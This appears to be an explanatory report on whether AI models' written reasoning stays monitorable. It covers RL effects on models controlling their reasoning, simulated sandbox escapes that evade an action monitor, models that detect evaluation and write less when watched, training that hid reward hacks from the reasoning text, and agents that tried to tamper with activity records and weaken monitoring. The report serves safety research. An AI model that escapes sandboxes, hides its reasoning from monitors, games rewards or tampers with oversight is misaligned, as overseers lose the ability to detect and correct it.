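The effect of reinforcement learning (RL) is also less clear than it first seemed. In March, OpenAI reported that control fell by more than a factor of ten during RL training of a 7-billion-parameter open model on maths problems. In November, it found that RL and model-generated training data can increase control. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Rewarding correct answers to maths problems does not reward a model for controlling its text, but rewarding a broader mixture of tasks that includes following detailed instructions might. Data written by other models may increase control because it can contain many examples of reasoning text, which can teach a model to imitate reasoning like any other style.

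All these tests measure how well models follow an explicit request. A model that can leave out a topic when a user asks may never do so unasked, and AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. The tests could also underestimate the risk. OpenAI notes that models control some features of their reasoning better than others, and its tasks cover only a narrow range of those features.

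### When models know about the monitor

AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach and do, while a monitor watched. The monitor could read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, according to 凤凰网. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for AISI's newest test model, which it identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

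These percentages exclude runs where a model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so the 45% measures what the model can do when it tries, not how a released model would behave. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated series of actions.

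Models also behave differently when they suspect they are being watched. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. Announcing a monitor may therefore leave overseers with less text to read, and a model may behave well in a test because it suspects it is being tested.

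Overseers can currently tell that a model suspects it is being tested mainly because the model writes this down. If models could reach the same conclusion without writing it, their written reasoning would look more innocent and test results would be harder to interpret. Ward and colleagues think three minutes of hidden reasoning may be enough for a model to conclude that it is being tested.

### Training that drives misconduct out of the text

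Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less informative by rewarding or penalising its content. Google estimated this effect in its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, in a passage that Cheng quotes. Its researchers analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put training pressure on the model's reasoning text. They looked for reward hacks, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

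During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks not mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The two trends compound each other. Suppose the model began with 100 hacks, about 11 of them unmentioned. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned, so the number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving.

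Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the reward. The model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning. This is good evidence that pressure on the written reasoning, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the decline in the other run. But the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a full-scale model.

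The result also doesn't show what happened to the missing reasoning. The model may have started to plan its hacks in its activations, or it may have needed no plan because exploiting the flaw had become a habit. It could also have described the same steps in more innocent words. Researchers would have to examine the activations to distinguish these explanations, for example by testing whether a representation of the hack appeared before the model began to carry it out.

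Even at the end of the run, the reasoning mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks. A text monitor would have become much less reliable, but not useless. OpenAI has committed not to apply such pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models, and Korbak and colleagues recommend that all developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

Avoiding direct pressure on written reasoning won't prevent every decline in monitorability, because hidden reasoning can also grow as a model gets better at prediction. Training can also make models easier to monitor, as with the repair method in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, but nobody has yet reported using it on a model as capable as Astra.

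### What long tasks still bring into the text

Written reasoning remains useful mainly because models can do far more with it than without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the length of software tasks that models can complete with a chain of thought doubled every 182 days. That is about fourfold growth a year, while the no-CoT horizon only doubles. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out. If both trends continued, models could do a shrinking share of their work without writing it down, but Astra's result in maths is a reason to doubt that the trends will continue.

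Longer text is also harder for a model to control. In OpenAI's March tests, models followed instructions about their reasoning less often when they reasoned for longer, and AISI found that recent models also had trouble leaving something out of a very long text. An agent that works for hours has many chances to mention what it is doing, and a monitor may need only one mention to detect it.

Some of the most serious recent misconduct was visible in the models' written reasoning. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own activity records and to weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work. 凤凰网 reports that their reasoning was transparent, and that METR found no evidence that the agents had succeeded in altering the reasoning itself. Discovered cases may overrepresent misconduct that models wrote about openly, but these show that a capable model can still write out a harmful plan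 even when it doesn't need to.

AISI thinks monitoring is most useful when misconduct is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. *Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic, and says that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely no longer do the job OpenAI now relies on it for.

The disagreement depends partly on how much hidden reasoning a harmful task needs. Models can do less when they can't write out their reasoning, which is somewhat reassuring to someone who expects danger to come from long, difficult schemes. But this limit offers little protection against short decisions, such as cheating on a test. A model could do the reasoning for those without writing it down, so the overseer depends on the model writing it down anyway.
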